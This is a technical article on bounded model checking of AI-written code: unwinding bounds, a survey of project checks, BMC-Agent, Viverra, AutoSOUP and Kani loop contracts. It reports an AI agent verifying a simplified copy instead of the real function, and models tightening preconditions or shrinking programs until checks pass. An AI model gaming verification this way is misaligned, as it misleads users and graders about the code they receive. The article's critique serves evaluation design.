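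How a grader uses the check also affects which defects remain. In the embedded study, low loop or string limits hid five of the original 89 defects, or 6%. After the first check exposed 66, those five made up 22% of the remaining 23. If a model revises its program until it passes a bounded check, as Claude 2 did in VERT, the counterexamples help it repair only the faults within the bound. Repeating the same check will not find faults beyond the bound, so a further test should use larger inputs or a different property.

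## Which bounds people choose: 2,005 checks in 24 projects

Amusuo and colleagues started every loop in the embedded code at a bound of 1 and rarely had to go far above it. Software projects that run bounded model checkers on their own code also tend to use small bounds. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026), Kolyakov, Calvo, Amusuo and Davis collected and reran 2,005 checks from 24 open-source projects, half of which use CBMC and half Kani. Amusuo and Davis also worked on the embedded study.

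### How the researchers chose and reran the checks

The researchers searched GitHub and Sourcegraph, a code search service, for markers such as `__CPROVER_assume` and `#[kani::proof]`, and found 1,602 repositories. After they removed copies, tutorials and benchmarks, 457 remained. They picked 24 of these, favouring popular and mature projects from different fields. They include the FreeRTOS kernel, Amazon's encryption library s2n-tls and Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. The sample is not random, so less established projects may choose bounds differently.

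Each distinct combination of harness, source files, settings and function contracts (statements of what a function requires and guarantees) counts as one check, so one harness run under two settings counts as two. Projects contribute from 5 checks (rust-bitcoin) to 218 (mldsa-native, a digital signature library), so the overall percentages mostly describe a few large contributors. The commit histories showed signs of AI assistance for only 5.2% of the checks, so the figures mainly reflect human choices.

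The researchers ran each check with the project's own settings and allowed it 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. Within those limits, 1,896 checks finished, and another 52 finished under higher limits. Of the 57 that never finished, 54 ran out of time or memory.

None of the finished checks found a violation of a real property. This is unsurprising because the projects run these checks routinely and their developers have presumably fixed what the checks found. Two checks, both from FreeRTOS-Cellular-Interface, failed only their unwinding assertions, so both would have passed with those assertions off.

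### Half of the explicit bounds are two or less

| | CBMC | Kani | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1,320 | 685 | 2,005 |
| Checks with an explicit bound | 909 (69%) | 173 (25%) | 1,082 (54%) |
| Mean of the largest bound in each check | 15.2 | 21.5 | 16.2 |
| Projects that write loop invariants | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 24 |

A check can set several bounds, so Kolyakov and colleagues recorded the largest one in each. The median is 2 and the maximum is 1,515. The mean is eight times the median because a minority of checks use much larger bounds. Kani can unroll loops automatically, which may be why fewer of its checks set an explicit bound.

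Both tools count evaluations of the loop condition, so a bound of 2 allows only one complete iteration. In at least half of the checks with an explicit bound, the loops under that bound complete at most one iteration.

Many of these bounds may be defaults that nobody chose for the function in question. The build file that s2n-tls uses for its checks, *Makefile.common* in Debian's copy, keeps the CBMC starter kit's default bound of 1 unless a check overrides it. The study's counts suggest that other projects do something similar. Two CBMC projects set no numeric bounds. If these are mlkem-native and mldsa-native, which rely on loop contracts, then 909 of the remaining 912 CBMC checks have a bound. It is unlikely that almost every function has a loop that needs one, so a shared default is more plausible.

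Only mlkem-native, mldsa-native and the timekeeping library hifitime contain *loop invariants*, conditions that every iteration preserves and that let the checker avoid unrolling. The three projects have about 326 invariant clauses in total. Across all the projects, 408 checks switch on loop contracts, which is exactly the number of checks in mlkem-native and mldsa-native together. Both libraries probably switch the option on everywhere, even for functions without loops, so 408 is not a count of unbounded proofs.

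### When a bound of two is enough

A bound of 2 can be enough, because some functions have no loop, or one that runs at most once. In other checks, a contract replaces a called function's looping code, so CBMC and Kani have no loops to unroll inside that function. The checks in the study contain 1,456 replacements for called functions, and 725 of them use a verified contract.

The harness can also keep a loop short by limiting its input. Amazon's *Makefile.aws hash table*, a build file from aws-c-common (one of the 24 projects), caps the hash table at 4 entries, and Amazon's *Makefile.aws byte buf* caps byte buffers at 10 bytes.

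All 24 projects enable unwinding assertions. Where these hold, a pass at a bound of 2 covers every loop iteration the harness's inputs can cause, but the harness may not allow large enough inputs.

The comment beside the 10-byte limit explains that it is high enough to cover all the code in the buffer functions and low enough that every proof finishes in under a minute. Neither reason concerns the buffer sizes that real callers use. Full line coverage is also a weak test of a loop bound, as the string-copying defects in the embedded code showed. The median check in the 24 projects covers 98% of the lines it could reach, but this doesn't show whether its bounds are adequate.

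Kolyakov and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the bounds they found are sufficient for the intended properties or mainly keep the amount of computation down.

Running time is probably not always the reason people choose small bounds. The median check takes 0.62 seconds from start to finish, so many checks could probably handle larger inputs. How much larger depends on how quickly the running time grows with the bound.

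### How nested loops multiply the code

Consider a function that visits every cell of a square grid:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    for (j = 0; j < n; j++)
        BODY
```

If the harness lets n be at most 2, each loop needs a bound of 3. CBMC makes three copies of the outer loop's body, and each of these contains three copies of the inner one:

```
outer copy 1:   BODY   BODY   BODY
outer copy 2:   BODY   BODY   BODY
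outer copy 3:   BODY   BODY   BODY
```

The formula contains nine copies of BODY, although no run executes it more than four times. If n can be as large as 10, the bound is 11 and there are 121 copies. If n can be as large as 100, there are 10,201 copies, and a third nested loop would raise that to just over a million. In general, a bound of K on d nested loops produces K^d copies of the innermost body.

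A single bound for all loops can waste much of this work. Suppose the outer loop handles up to 100 records and the inner loop handles up to 3 fields in each. A global bound must be 101 to cover the outer loop. If the number of fields is unknown, CBMC also unrolls the inner loop 101 times, which again gives 10,201 copies. Separate bounds of 101 and 4 give 404. Of the checks with explicit bounds, 63% set only a global one. Diffblue also warns that formula size is often hard to control with `--unwind`.

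### Measured costs in the Delft thesis

In the bachelor's thesis *Exploring The Relationship Between Unwind Bound and Model Checking Complexity in CBMC* (Delft University of Technology), Frânculescu (2026) measured this growth for six small programs, two from each of three categories. Frânculescu ran CBMC 6.8.0 on a machine with 16 GB of memory and recorded time, memory use and formula size at bounds of up to 100.

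Formula size here means the number of *clauses*, the elementary conditions that the solver has to satisfy together:

| Bound | Binary search, clauses | Bubble sort, clauses | Bubble sort, time | Merge sort, clauses | Merge sort, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36,878 | 20,277 | 0.07 s | 273,610 | 0.59 s |
| 10 | 65,048 | 128,351 | 0.22 s | 1,256,265 | 3.95 s |
| 20 | 121,763 | 638,709 | 0.84 s | 5,404,100 | 41.88 s |
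| 50 | 294,908 | 4,543,771 | 6.47 s | 36,616,727 | 3,081.84 s |
| 100 | 593,483 | 19,684,749 | 32.58 s | Timed out | Timed out |

Binary search has one loop, and each additional unwinding adds just under 6,000 clauses. The growth continues up to a bound of 100, although a correct search of an array with 32-bit indices never needs more than 32 iterations. CBMC adds the extra copies of the loop body even if no run can reach them. Frânculescu therefore concludes that the computation a check requires depends on how the loops are arranged, not on how fast the program runs.

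Bubble sort has two nested loops. When the bound doubles from 50 to 100, the number of clauses grows by a factor of 4.3, memory by a factor of four and time by a factor of five. These increases are close to the factor of four expected from the grid example.

Merge sort is much harder to check. The number of clauses grows roughly with the square of the bound, as it does for bubble sort, but solving time rises far more steeply, from 0.59 seconds at a bound of 5 to 51 minutes at 50. The thesis describes merge sort's growth as exponential, but even the solving time isn't quite exponential. Exponential growth would multiply the time by the same factor for every additional unwinding, and here that factor averages 1.46 between bounds of 5 and 10 but 1.15 between 20 and 50. Four measurements are too few to fit a curve with confidence.

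Solving time also depends on what the loop does. Merge sort at a bound of 20 has about a quarter as many clauses as bubble sort at a bound of 100, yet it takes longer to solve. Frânculescu attributes the difference to pointers, since CBMC has to consider which pointers might refer to the same memory.

Some of the thesis's results should be read with caution. A program that converts a linked list has exactly the same numbers of variables and clauses as merge sort at bounds of 5, 10 and 20. Two different programs are unlikely to match exactly, so the two sets of results should count as one. Raising the bound doesn't make the two floating-point programs any harder to check, because neither has a loop that the bound affects. Bubble sort passes even at a bound of 1, which is possible only if its array had at most one element in that run or the unwinding assertions were off.

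Larger studies also found that the amount of code is a poor predictor of running time. Amusuo and colleagues found that formula size explained 85% of the variation in running time, while program size explained 3%. In the study of 24 projects, running times differed up to 10,000-fold between checks that cover similar amounts of code.

A fast check can therefore become impractical at a moderately larger bound, as many did in FormAI's trial runs. Checking merge sort at a bound of 5 takes about as long as the median check in the 24 projects, but at 50 it would far exceed the study's 15-minute limit. The same run would finish within the six-hour limit that the s2n-tls build file sets for each check.

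### Copying a common bound or accepting a default

Suppose a grader uses the median bound of 2 for `fill`, with n capped at 20. If unwinding assertions are on, the check fails because the loop can run longer than the bound allows. Lowering the cap to 1 gives a complete pass, but the check then covers only calls that write at most one byte to a 16-byte buffer.

The projects' developers can set bounds for functions they know, and they can see which inputs the callers supply. A grader who applies the same number to thousands of AI-written programs doesn't know each program this way, and neither does an AI agent that copies bounds from existing harnesses. Working out the bound from the input sizes that the specification allows is safer. If the check is then too slow, the grader can try separate bounds for each loop before lowering the cap. Frânculescu recommends raising the bound gradually, which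 also gives some warning of how fast the running time is growing.

A grader can safely accept the starter kit's default loop bound of 1 only while unwinding assertions stay on. If they are off or ignored, this default produces truncated passes like those in FormAI's first dataset.

Copying an existing harness can also copy a mistake that verification does not catch. Kolyakov and colleagues found mistakes in the properties or assumptions of 35 harnesses, 34 of which still passed. One of them, in the Rust library x86_64, was meant to check only the inputs that do not cause a panic. Its condition for a panic was that an address differs from A or differs from B. Since A and B are different, every address meets that condition, so the assumption excluded every input. No loop bound would have exposed the mistake, but Clarke and Kroening's test of replacing the property with "false" would have.

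## BMC-Agent and Viverra: automatic bounded checks of AI-written code

A language model can also read a function and choose bounds for it, instead of copying them from existing harnesses. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, in which language-model agents prepare a check for each function and CBMC or Kani runs it. Its authors include Daniel Kroening of CBMC and Lucas Cordeiro of ESBMC. *VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes Viverra, a system in which the model also writes the C program, adds assertions about it, and then shrinks the program until its loops fit a bound of 5.

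### What the agents choose and what the solver decides

One of BMC-Agent's agents writes a contract for every function, with a *precondition* that callers must meet and a *postcondition* that holds on return. The agent works from the function's code and a limited number of its call sites. It needs the call sites because a contract based only on faulty code can define the fault as intended behavior.

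A second agent configures the check by choosing the unwinding bounds, the time limit and the optional properties, such as integer overflow. It also decides which called functions to include in full. BMC-Agent replaces the rest with *stubs*, stand-ins that return any value their contracts allow. A fixed rule, which the agent cannot override, includes certain small functions without loops.

Ordinary code then builds the harness, which assumes the precondition, calls the function and asserts the postcondition. The solver's answer is reliable for that query, but it does not show whether the agents chose a useful query. Sun and colleagues list the checks on each agent's output. Those for the configuration agent include the rule about small functions and a return to default settings if a proposal fails. None of them tests whether a bound is large enough, so only an unwinding assertion could reveal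 that.

BMC-Agent records each function as "verified clean", as having a counterexample, or as inconclusive. "Verified clean" means that the checker found no violation within the bounds, given the contract, the assumptions and the stubs. Timeouts and tool errors count as inconclusive. It also counts a success as inconclusive if no conditions were checked, as in CBMC's pass on the absolute-value function. The current version of the paper does not state whether unwinding assertions were on, so a "verified clean" function may have only a truncated pass.

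### The packet parser

The paper's main example is a packet parser that the researchers built around a helper from an AI-generated operating system. The helper, `read_u32`, combines four bytes into a number without checking that four bytes are available. In outline, the function that uses it most is:

```
decode_header(buf, len):
    if len < 8: return 0
    count = read_u32(buf + 4)
    if 8 + count * 4 > len: return 0      (computed in 64 bits)
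    sum = 0
    for i = 0 to count - 1:
        sum = sum + read_u32(buf + 8 + i * 4)
    return sum
```

The agent's first precondition for `read_u32` requires only that the pointer `p` is not null. The solver finds a counterexample in which `p` points to fewer than four readable bytes, so the function reads past the end. BMC-Agent finds no caller that can supply such a pointer, so it does not report a defect. It tightens the precondition to require at least four readable bytes, and the solver then proves the function safe. When BMC-Agent checks the callers, it replaces `read_u32` with a stub, and each caller has to establish the new precondition.

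The helper has no loop, so its result covers every input the contract allows. An unwinding bound limits only the loop in `decode_header`. That loop runs `count` times, and `count` comes from the packet. With a bound of 4, as CBMC counts it, a run can add up at most three numbers before returning. A 1,500-byte packet can hold 373 numbers, which would need a bound of 374.

If unwinding assertions are on, the check fails at a bound of 4, and an agent may respond by restricting the inputs. Which input it restricts can determine whether the check finds a bug. Suppose the programmer had computed `8 + count * 4` in 32 bits. With a count of 2^30, the product wraps to zero, an 8-byte packet passes the length test, and the loop's first read is out of bounds. Limiting `len` to 20 keeps the correct version's loop to three iterations and still allows that packet, so the checker finds the bug. Limiting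 `count` to 3 excludes the packet, so the faulty function passes.

### Defects in an operating system and a compiler

Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on two programs written with AI. VibeOS is a hobby operating system of about 15,000 lines of C, written with substantial help from language models. CCC is a 50,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote in Rust. The results changed between versions of the paper:

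| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| VibeOS functions checked | 675 | 600 |
| Confirmed defects in VibeOS | 34 | 21 |
| Confirmed defects in CCC | 25 | 7 |
| Clean and inconclusive totals | Not given | Not given |
| Unwinding bound | 4 for VibeOS; 4 by default for CCC, raised to 16 on a retry | Not given |

Without the clean and inconclusive totals, a reader cannot tell how many of the other VibeOS functions passed and how many timed out.

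The earlier version's results depended heavily on the steps after the solver. In VibeOS, BMC-Agent grouped the counterexamples into 145 reports. It then used fixed rules and a language model to classify 34 as realistic, 85 as unrealistic and 26 as uncertain. Sixteen of the 34 realistic reports were in stb_truetype, a font library that VibeOS copied from another project, so they provide little evidence about AI-written code.

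In CCC, 24 of the 25 defects were crashes in public functions that did not check their arguments, though every existing caller inside the compiler supplied valid ones. Sun and colleagues counted these as real bugs because an attacker might reach the functions another way, but would call all 24 "latent" if security were not the concern. The remaining defect was in a rounding function, which returns a wrong answer when its arithmetic would overflow.

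Most of these faults need only one bad argument, so they appear at almost any loop bound. According to the earlier version, BMC-Agent will miss bugs that need more than four iterations, and one of the examples there seems to be such a bug. VibeOS's `vfs_lookup` splits a file path at its slashes and stores the parts in an array with 32 places, without checking for a 33rd. A path with 33 one-letter parts is 66 characters long, well within the 256 that the function accepts.

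The paper says that CBMC found this overflow and a second fault in the same run. But the bad write happens in the 33rd iteration, which a bound of 4 cannot reach, and the paper's counterexample is a path one character long. Unless BMC-Agent raised the bound, which the paper does not mention, a model or a person must have noticed the overflow by reading the code.

The clean results in CCC also depend on small inputs. BMC-Agent verified that a function for hashing symbol names matches a reference formula for arbitrary bytes, up to a length limit. If that limit was the default of four bytes, the result does not cover a name as short as `printf`.

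### How a failed unwinding assertion can shrink the inputs

The earlier version used CBMC 5.95.1, which leaves unwinding assertions off by default. Its examples include failed unwinding assertions, so BMC-Agent must have turned them on for at least those checks.

In one case, an unwinding assertion failed at a bound of 4 in VibeOS's `calloc`, which multiplies two numbers to get a size, allocates that many bytes and sets them to zero in a loop. BMC-Agent classified the failure as an artefact of the bound and tightened the precondition to exclude the runs that caused it. For the assertion to hold, the new precondition must limit the loop to three bytes, so a clean result under that contract would not cover allocations of four or more bytes.

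The second run produced a counterexample, which Sun and colleagues attribute to an overflow in the multiplication. But the printed values are 2^63 and 0, and their product is zero without any overflow. The multiplication can still overflow, because 2^32 times 2^32 wraps around to zero, and someone had already reported this on VibeOS's issue tracker. The tighter precondition still allowed the overflow only because the wrapped size was small.

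BMC-Agent treated a similar failure in VibeOS's program loader as a confirmed defect. The loader reads the number of entries its loop must process from a file, and a malicious file can contain a huge number. Both loops eventually end, but both exceeded the same bound. The verdicts differed because of judgements about which inputs are realistic, so they could change if a different model made those judgements.

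For Rust, the earlier version retries automatically. If a loop exceeds its bound, BMC-Agent raises the bound from 4 to 16, which removes no inputs. If Kani times out, BMC-Agent reduces the maximum length of input arrays from 4 to 2 and then to 1. As with the advice in Kani's tutorial, the risk is that a function can become "verified clean" because the retry removed the inputs on which it fails.

BMC-Agent guards against overly strict preconditions by accepting a tighter one only if all inputs that the observed callers can supply already satisfy it. If every caller of a function passes at most three items, a limit of three is justified inside that program. But the VibeOS code never calls `calloc`, so BMC-Agent had no caller inputs to compare with the function's new precondition.

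### Viverra's definitions and assertions

Viverra defines its bound more precisely. A *k-bounded execution* is a run in which no loop jumps back to its start more than k times. A *k-bounded invariant* is an assertion that holds at its place in the program on every such run. Viverra's checks include unwinding assertions.

A finished check gives an assertion one of three statuses:

- *Verified*: the assertion is a k-bounded invariant.
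- *Conditionally verified*: it is one if the checker assumes that earlier assertions hold.
- *Falsified*: the checker found a counterexample within the bound, even with those assumptions.

A fourth status, *unknown*, covers timeouts. The assumptions behind a conditional result can include assertions that the checker has already falsified, so the result may cover only some of the program's runs.

A model first lists safety and correctness properties in plain English from the task description. It then writes the program and turns the properties into assertions at the start and end of each function. The prompt forbids trivial assertions, but the paper's bubble-sort example contains one. After executing `*total_swaps = local_total_swaps`, the program asserts that the two values are equal. This assertion is meant to check that the program counts its swaps correctly, but it would hold whatever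 the count was. The example's other assertion, that the array is sorted at the end, does test the algorithm.

Wu and colleagues tested Viverra on 17 programming tasks using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each check had a bound of k = 5 and a limit of 60 seconds per solver. Viverra ran CBMC and ESBMC in parallel and used the first definite answer. It verified 474 of 514 assertions (92%) outright and five conditionally. Fourteen of the 35 unverified assertions came from a program that adds numbers in different bases. The researchers found no error in the program's logic and attributed these 14 results to the checker's approximation of some operations.

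### What five iterations leave of each program

Most of the tasks need loops that run more than five times, so before the check the model lowers the constants in the program until every loop runs at most five times. CBMC and ESBMC check this reduced program, and Viverra then copies the verified statements into the original program.

The paper does not print the reduced programs. The third column below follows from the rule that no loop may run more than five times:

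| Task | Size in the task description | What the reduced program can do | Verified outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | Up to 100 numbers | Sort up to 5 numbers | 10 of 10 |
| Letter shifting | Up to 1,024 characters | Process up to 5 characters | 19 of 19 |
| Game of Life | Runs forever, grid up to 50 × 50 | Run for 5 generations | 17 of 17 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Up to about 1,000 turns | Play 5 turns | 85 of 85 |
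| Connect Four | Up to about 1,000 turns | Play 5 turns | 56 of 59 |

In tic-tac-toe, the first player can win no earlier than the fifth turn, the second no earlier than the sixth, and a draw takes nine turns. All 85 assertions passed, although the reduced game can never reach a draw or a win for the second player. In Connect Four, nobody can win before the seventh turn, so the reduced game never has a winner.

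CBMC's `--unwind 5` allows only four complete iterations, so if Viverra passes k to CBMC unchanged, a loop reduced to exactly five iterations will fail its unwinding assertion.

The main limitation, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, is that a property can hold in the reduced program and fail in the original. They therefore call the results "bounded evidence". Suppose a sorting program counted its swaps in an 8-bit variable, which holds at most 255. Five numbers need at most 10 swaps, but 24 numbers in reverse order need 276. An assertion that the count is correct would pass at k = 5 but be false in the program the user receives.

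### How the user sees the bound

Viverra marks each verified statement with a comment that begins `//FACT [k=5]` and adds `cond` and a list of assumptions if the result is conditional. The tag gives the bound but not the constants the model changed to meet it. Someone who reads "the array is sorted" beside `[k=5]` has to infer that the checker checked no arrays longer than five elements.

The researchers also tested whether the comments help people understand code. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered ten multiple-choice questions about the programs, and only some of them saw the comments. Those who did were more accurate on eight questions. However, each question was based on a verified assertion, so the comments restated the answer, which weakens the evidence that they help people understand code.

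The study does not show whether readers understand the bound, because participants may never have seen one. The paper describes the comments in the study simply as `//FACT:`, and the prompt that produced them has no place for k.

### AutoSOUP: a bound for each loop from the size of the buffer

*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct way for a model to choose loop bounds. AutoSOUP builds CBMC harnesses for C code and first chooses loop bounds for coverage, as did the earlier embedded study, which shares some of its authors.

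For loops that could still continue, it then uses a model to assess whether more iterations could cause a memory error nearby. If so, the model estimates the smallest bound likely to expose the error, using details such as the buffer's size and how far each iteration moves. In the paper's example, a loop that writes to a 10-element buffer gets a bound of 11. The same reasoning gives a bound of 17 for `fill`.

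AutoSOUP accepts the new bound only if the check still finishes and covers at least as much code as before. If the bound makes the check too slow, AutoSOUP reports it without applying it, so the user knows that a larger check is still needed. Because the bound is meant to expose an error rather than to let the loop finish, a check that passes may still have cut the loop short.

Amusuo and colleagues tested AutoSOUP with OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex on four embedded operating systems. It exposed two thirds of 60 known vulnerabilities they had put back into the code. They also ran Seeker, a checker that gives every loop a bound of 20, on the 57 affected functions. Seeker timed out on 23 of them and stopped with an error on 12. They attribute the timeouts partly to the uniform bound and partly to Seeker's lack of suitable models for the surrounding code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect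 of the bound.

They also asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write the harnesses without AutoSOUP's step-by-step checks. Codex produced a harness for 98% of the functions, but only 32% of the harnesses were structurally valid. When it could not compile or verify the real function, it often wrote a simpler copy and verified that instead. A grader who looked only for a successful verdict could have accepted a proof about the copy.

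*KaPilot* (2026) uses agents to write Kani specifications for unsafe Rust, where the compiler does not guarantee memory safety. The researchers evaluated it on 124 functions. A precondition in such a specification can limit the size of the input, so an agent can narrow what a check covers without changing the unwinding bound.

### When an AI system sets the bound for AI-written code

Fixing the bound in advance lets the grader apply the same limit to every program and prevents the model that wrote the code from lowering it after a failure. But a single bound rarely suits every loop.

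Fixing the bound also does little if the model can change something else. Viverra keeps k at 5 for every program, and the model makes the program smaller. The systems differ in what an agent can shrink and in how they check that choice:

| | Loop bound | How the check can lose inputs | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC-Agent | Agent chooses for each function | Tighter preconditions; shorter arrays on a retry (earlier version) | Observed callers must satisfy a tighter precondition |
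| Viverra | Fixed at 5 | Model lowers constants in the program | Reduced program must compile and its loops must fit the bound; k appears in the comment |
| AutoSOUP | Model estimates for each loop | Preconditions that remove counterexamples | Preconditions compared with callers; coverage must not fall |

With unwinding assertions on, an agent can safely choose the loop bound, because a bound that is too low makes the check fail. But the agent should not be allowed to respond to that failure by narrowing the inputs.

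A grader can therefore take the input sizes from the specification, fix them before the model writes any code, and let the agent choose bounds within them. The grader also has to run the check on the exact program the user will receive, because Viverra's reductions and Codex's simplified copies both produced verdicts about different code. If the agent proposes a tighter precondition, someone other than the code's author should have to approve it.

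This matters most when one model does every job. In Viverra, GPT-5.1 writes the program, chooses the properties and reduces the constants. A wrong assumption, such as that a list never has more than ten entries, can therefore end up in both the code and the assertions, and the checker would then confirm that the two agree. In BMC-Agent, the callers provide some outside evidence, but if a model wrote them too, they may rest on the same assumption.

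## Removing the bound: loop contracts in Kani and proofs of ML-KEM code

Kani and CBMC can use a *loop contract* to reason about a loop without unrolling it, so nobody has to choose an unwinding bound. The main part of the contract is a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every iteration. The contract can also list the variables that the loop may change.

### A counter that falls to 1

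Kani's documentation introduces loop contracts with a 64-bit number that counts down:

```
x = any 64-bit number, at least 1
while x > 1:
    x = x - 1
assert x == 1
```

The largest starting value is 2^64 − 1, so a complete pass by unrolling would need a bound that large, which no solver could handle.

The programmer supplies the invariant x ≥ 1, and Kani replaces the loop with code that has none:

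```
assert x >= 1              the invariant holds on entry
x = any 64-bit number      forget the value of x
assume x >= 1              keep only the invariant
if x > 1:
    x = x - 1              run one iteration
    assert x >= 1          the invariant still holds
    stop                   this run ends here
assert x == 1              continue after the loop
```

After Kani discards the value of x, x can stand for the counter at the start of any iteration. If x is above 1, Kani runs one iteration and checks that the invariant still holds. Otherwise, the loop has ended with x ≤ 1. The invariant guarantees x ≥ 1, so x is exactly 1 and the final assertion holds. In the documentation's run, all 99 checks passed in 0.39 seconds.

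This is induction, like ESBMC's k-induction, but the programmer supplies the condition to carry from one iteration to the next.

Kani must discard the value of every variable that the loop changes, but no others. In an example from Kani's design document, a variable y equals 1 throughout. If the list of changed variables included y, Kani would discard its value and could not prove that y is still 1 after the loop. If the list omits a variable that the loop changes, the proof fails. Kani normally works out the list itself, but it can miss fields that a called function modifies.

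The invariant for `fill` can be just "true" if n is at most 16, because the loop condition i < n already keeps every write inside the buffer. If n has no cap, the arbitrary iteration includes the case i = 16 and n = 17, so the checker reports the out-of-bounds write without anyone having to work out the bound of 17.

### Termination needs a separate proof

The code above assumes that the loop ends. Kani's documentation gives an example where it doesn't, because the loop condition is always true and the body leaves x unchanged. Kani reports that the assertion after the loop holds, although no run reaches it. Any assertion there would pass, even a false one, because no state satisfies the exit condition.

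A complete pass doesn't have this weakness, because its unwinding assertions prove that every covered run leaves the loop. Replacing unrolling with an invariant extends coverage to longer runs but loses the proof of termination.

The clause `loop_decreases(x)` restores the guarantee that the loop terminates. Kani records x at the start of the arbitrary iteration and asserts that x is smaller at the end. Since x cannot fall forever without dropping below zero, the loop must end. Delmas and colleagues say that Kani prints a warning when the clause is missing. The clause currently accepts only a single integer expression and does not apply to recursive functions.

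### A loop contract can leave the input size fixed

Kani's documentation also gives a loop contract for binary search. The invariant is that `lo` and `hi` stay in order and within the array, and the decreasing expression is `hi - lo`. The proof has no unwinding bound, but the function accepts only arrays of five elements. A search of five elements takes at most three iterations, so unrolling with a bound of 4 would cover the same runs.

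To prove the result for arrays of any length, the function and its harness must also leave the length open, as Diffblue's binary search contract for CBMC does. The Kani example also proves nothing about the answer "not found", because its invariant includes no condition on where the target could be.

### The constructs in the 2026 Kani paper

Delmas and colleagues combine loop contracts with three other constructs:

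| Construct | What it does | What remains limited |
|---|---|---|
| Loop contract | Replaces unrolling with one arbitrary iteration | No proof of termination without a decreasing expression |
| Function contract | Lets a caller use a verified postcondition instead of the function's code | The caller learns only what the postcondition states |
| Quantifier | States a condition for all values in a range | With the default type of solver, the range must be constant |
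| Stub | Replaces a function that Kani cannot analyse, such as a clock | Kani trusts the replacement without checking it |

Function contracts also cover recursion. Kani assumes the contract for the inner call and proves it for the outer one, but the user has to establish that the recursion ends. Kani does not support contracts for functions that call each other in a cycle.

The paper's first example is the greatest-common-divisor function whose bounded check had not finished after an hour. With a loop contract, Kani verifies it in 0.54 seconds, but the property it checks is weaker. The bounded harness asserted that the result divides both inputs, while the contract requires only that the result be positive. Delmas and colleagues changed the postcondition because the solver could not derive divisibility from the invariant.

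The invariant is that the working value a is positive and that every d from 1 to a divides both inputs exactly when it divides both working values, a and b. When the loop ends, b is 0. We can then show by hand that a divides both inputs by taking d = a.

However, the second part, as printed, should fail the check on the arbitrary iteration. Suppose both inputs are 6, with a = 2 and b = 4. The invariant holds, because 1 and 2 divide all of these numbers. The next iteration produces a = 4 and b = 2. Now d = 3 is in range, and it divides both inputs but not a. No real run reaches this state, but an induction proof has to cover it.

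Letting d range over all positive numbers would fix the invariant. The proof that the result is positive still holds, because it needs only the first part of the invariant. But the paper reports that all 202 checks passed, so either the invariant that was checked differs from the one in the paper or Kani did not evaluate the quantifier as intended.

### What contracts changed in Hifitime

The main case study is Hifitime, a Rust library for precise timekeeping. By 2024 it had 158 automatically generated harnesses, and 57 of them exceeded the project's limit of 60 seconds. The cause was a loop in `normalize`, a function that puts durations into standard form. Kani unrolled that loop again for every caller.

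Delmas and colleagues gave `normalize` a contract so that checks of its callers could use the postcondition instead of the function's body. Checks that had timed out at 90 seconds then took less than a second per caller.

They also added a loop contract to a multiplication function. Checking its loop takes 0.2 seconds with the contract and 91.8 seconds with unrolling. The loop's condition stops it after 19 iterations, so a bound of 20 would give a complete pass without the contract, which saves time here but covers no additional runs.

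The finished work has 153 proofs and found six new bugs. In one, the library subtracted instead of adding when converting some negative durations to nanoseconds. An existing test checked for the wrong answer, presumably because its author had copied it from the program's output. The contract was based on the documented meaning of the data type, so it exposed both mistakes.

The harnesses take up 1,674 lines, compared with about 9,500 lines of library code. That is 18%, although the paper gives 22%. Either ratio is much lower than the five lines of proof per line of code that the paper cites for Verus, though Verus can prove properties that Kani cannot express. The paper also gives 84 postconditions and 41 preconditions in one passage but 83 and 30 in another. Hifitime's checks take 42 minutes in total.

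Delmas and colleagues list several limits that contracts do not remove. Kani does not handle concurrent code or check the rules on overlapping pointers in unsafe Rust. It verifies generic functions separately for each concrete type. According to Kani's documentation, `while let` loops cannot have contracts.

An invariant that changes the program's state could make a proof wrong, and the two sources also differ on whether Kani checks for this. The paper describes a compile-time check that rejects such invariants, while the documentation warns that Kani does not check for them.

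### Two routes to 256 coefficients

Cryptographic code often has loops of fixed length, which makes complete unrolling possible at least in principle. ML-KEM is a standard for agreeing on secret keys, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It works with polynomials that have exactly 256 coefficients. One function in mlkem-native, a C implementation, brings every coefficient into the range from 0 to q − 1, where q is a constant:

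```
for i = 0 to 255:
    r[i] = reduce(r[i])
```

The developers of mlkem-native verify their code in CBMC with loop invariants. For this loop, an invariant can state that the first i coefficients are in range. One more iteration extends that to i + 1, so the whole polynomial is in range when the loop ends at i = 256, and CBMC doesn't need to make 256 copies of the body.

In *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added function contracts to ESBMC and reused the contracts from mlkem-native, but removed the loop invariants so that the checker had to unroll the loop instead. Every run of this loop has exactly 256 iterations. Once the unwinding assertions hold, no run goes past the bound, and the result is unconditional for that program. Checking a single input size doesn't exclude any valid inputs either, because the standard fixes that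 size.

Wang and colleagues call their bounded guarantee "strictly weaker" than the proof with invariants. It is weaker when an unwinding assertion fails or when the check uses shorter polynomials, as many of their experiments do. If the check uses full-length polynomials and the assertions hold, both methods cover every run of this loop.

In practice, using the function's contract takes less computation than unrolling its loop. The largest version of ML-KEM applies the function to four polynomials, so direct unrolling produces 1,024 copies of the loop body. With unrolling, ESBMC did not finish within 600 seconds, and CBMC took 599.7. When the tools checked the function once and used its contract at each call, ESBMC took 104.8 seconds and CBMC 239.9.

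These results do not verify the code that mlkem-native ships, because Wang and colleagues replaced some helper functions, written to take the same time for every input, with ordinary branches. They also checked only the range of the coefficients, not whether each reduction gives the correct value.

### Why checking functions separately should miss no bugs

Wang and colleagues claim that their method finds every bug in a caller that direct checking would find at the same bound. It has two phases:

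- *Enforce* checks the function alone. ESBMC assumes the precondition, runs the body with its loops unrolled up to the bound, and asserts the postcondition. It also checks that the function changed only the variables its contract lists.
- *Replace* checks the caller. ESBMC asserts the precondition at each call, gives the listed variables arbitrary values and assumes the postcondition. It does not look at the function's body.

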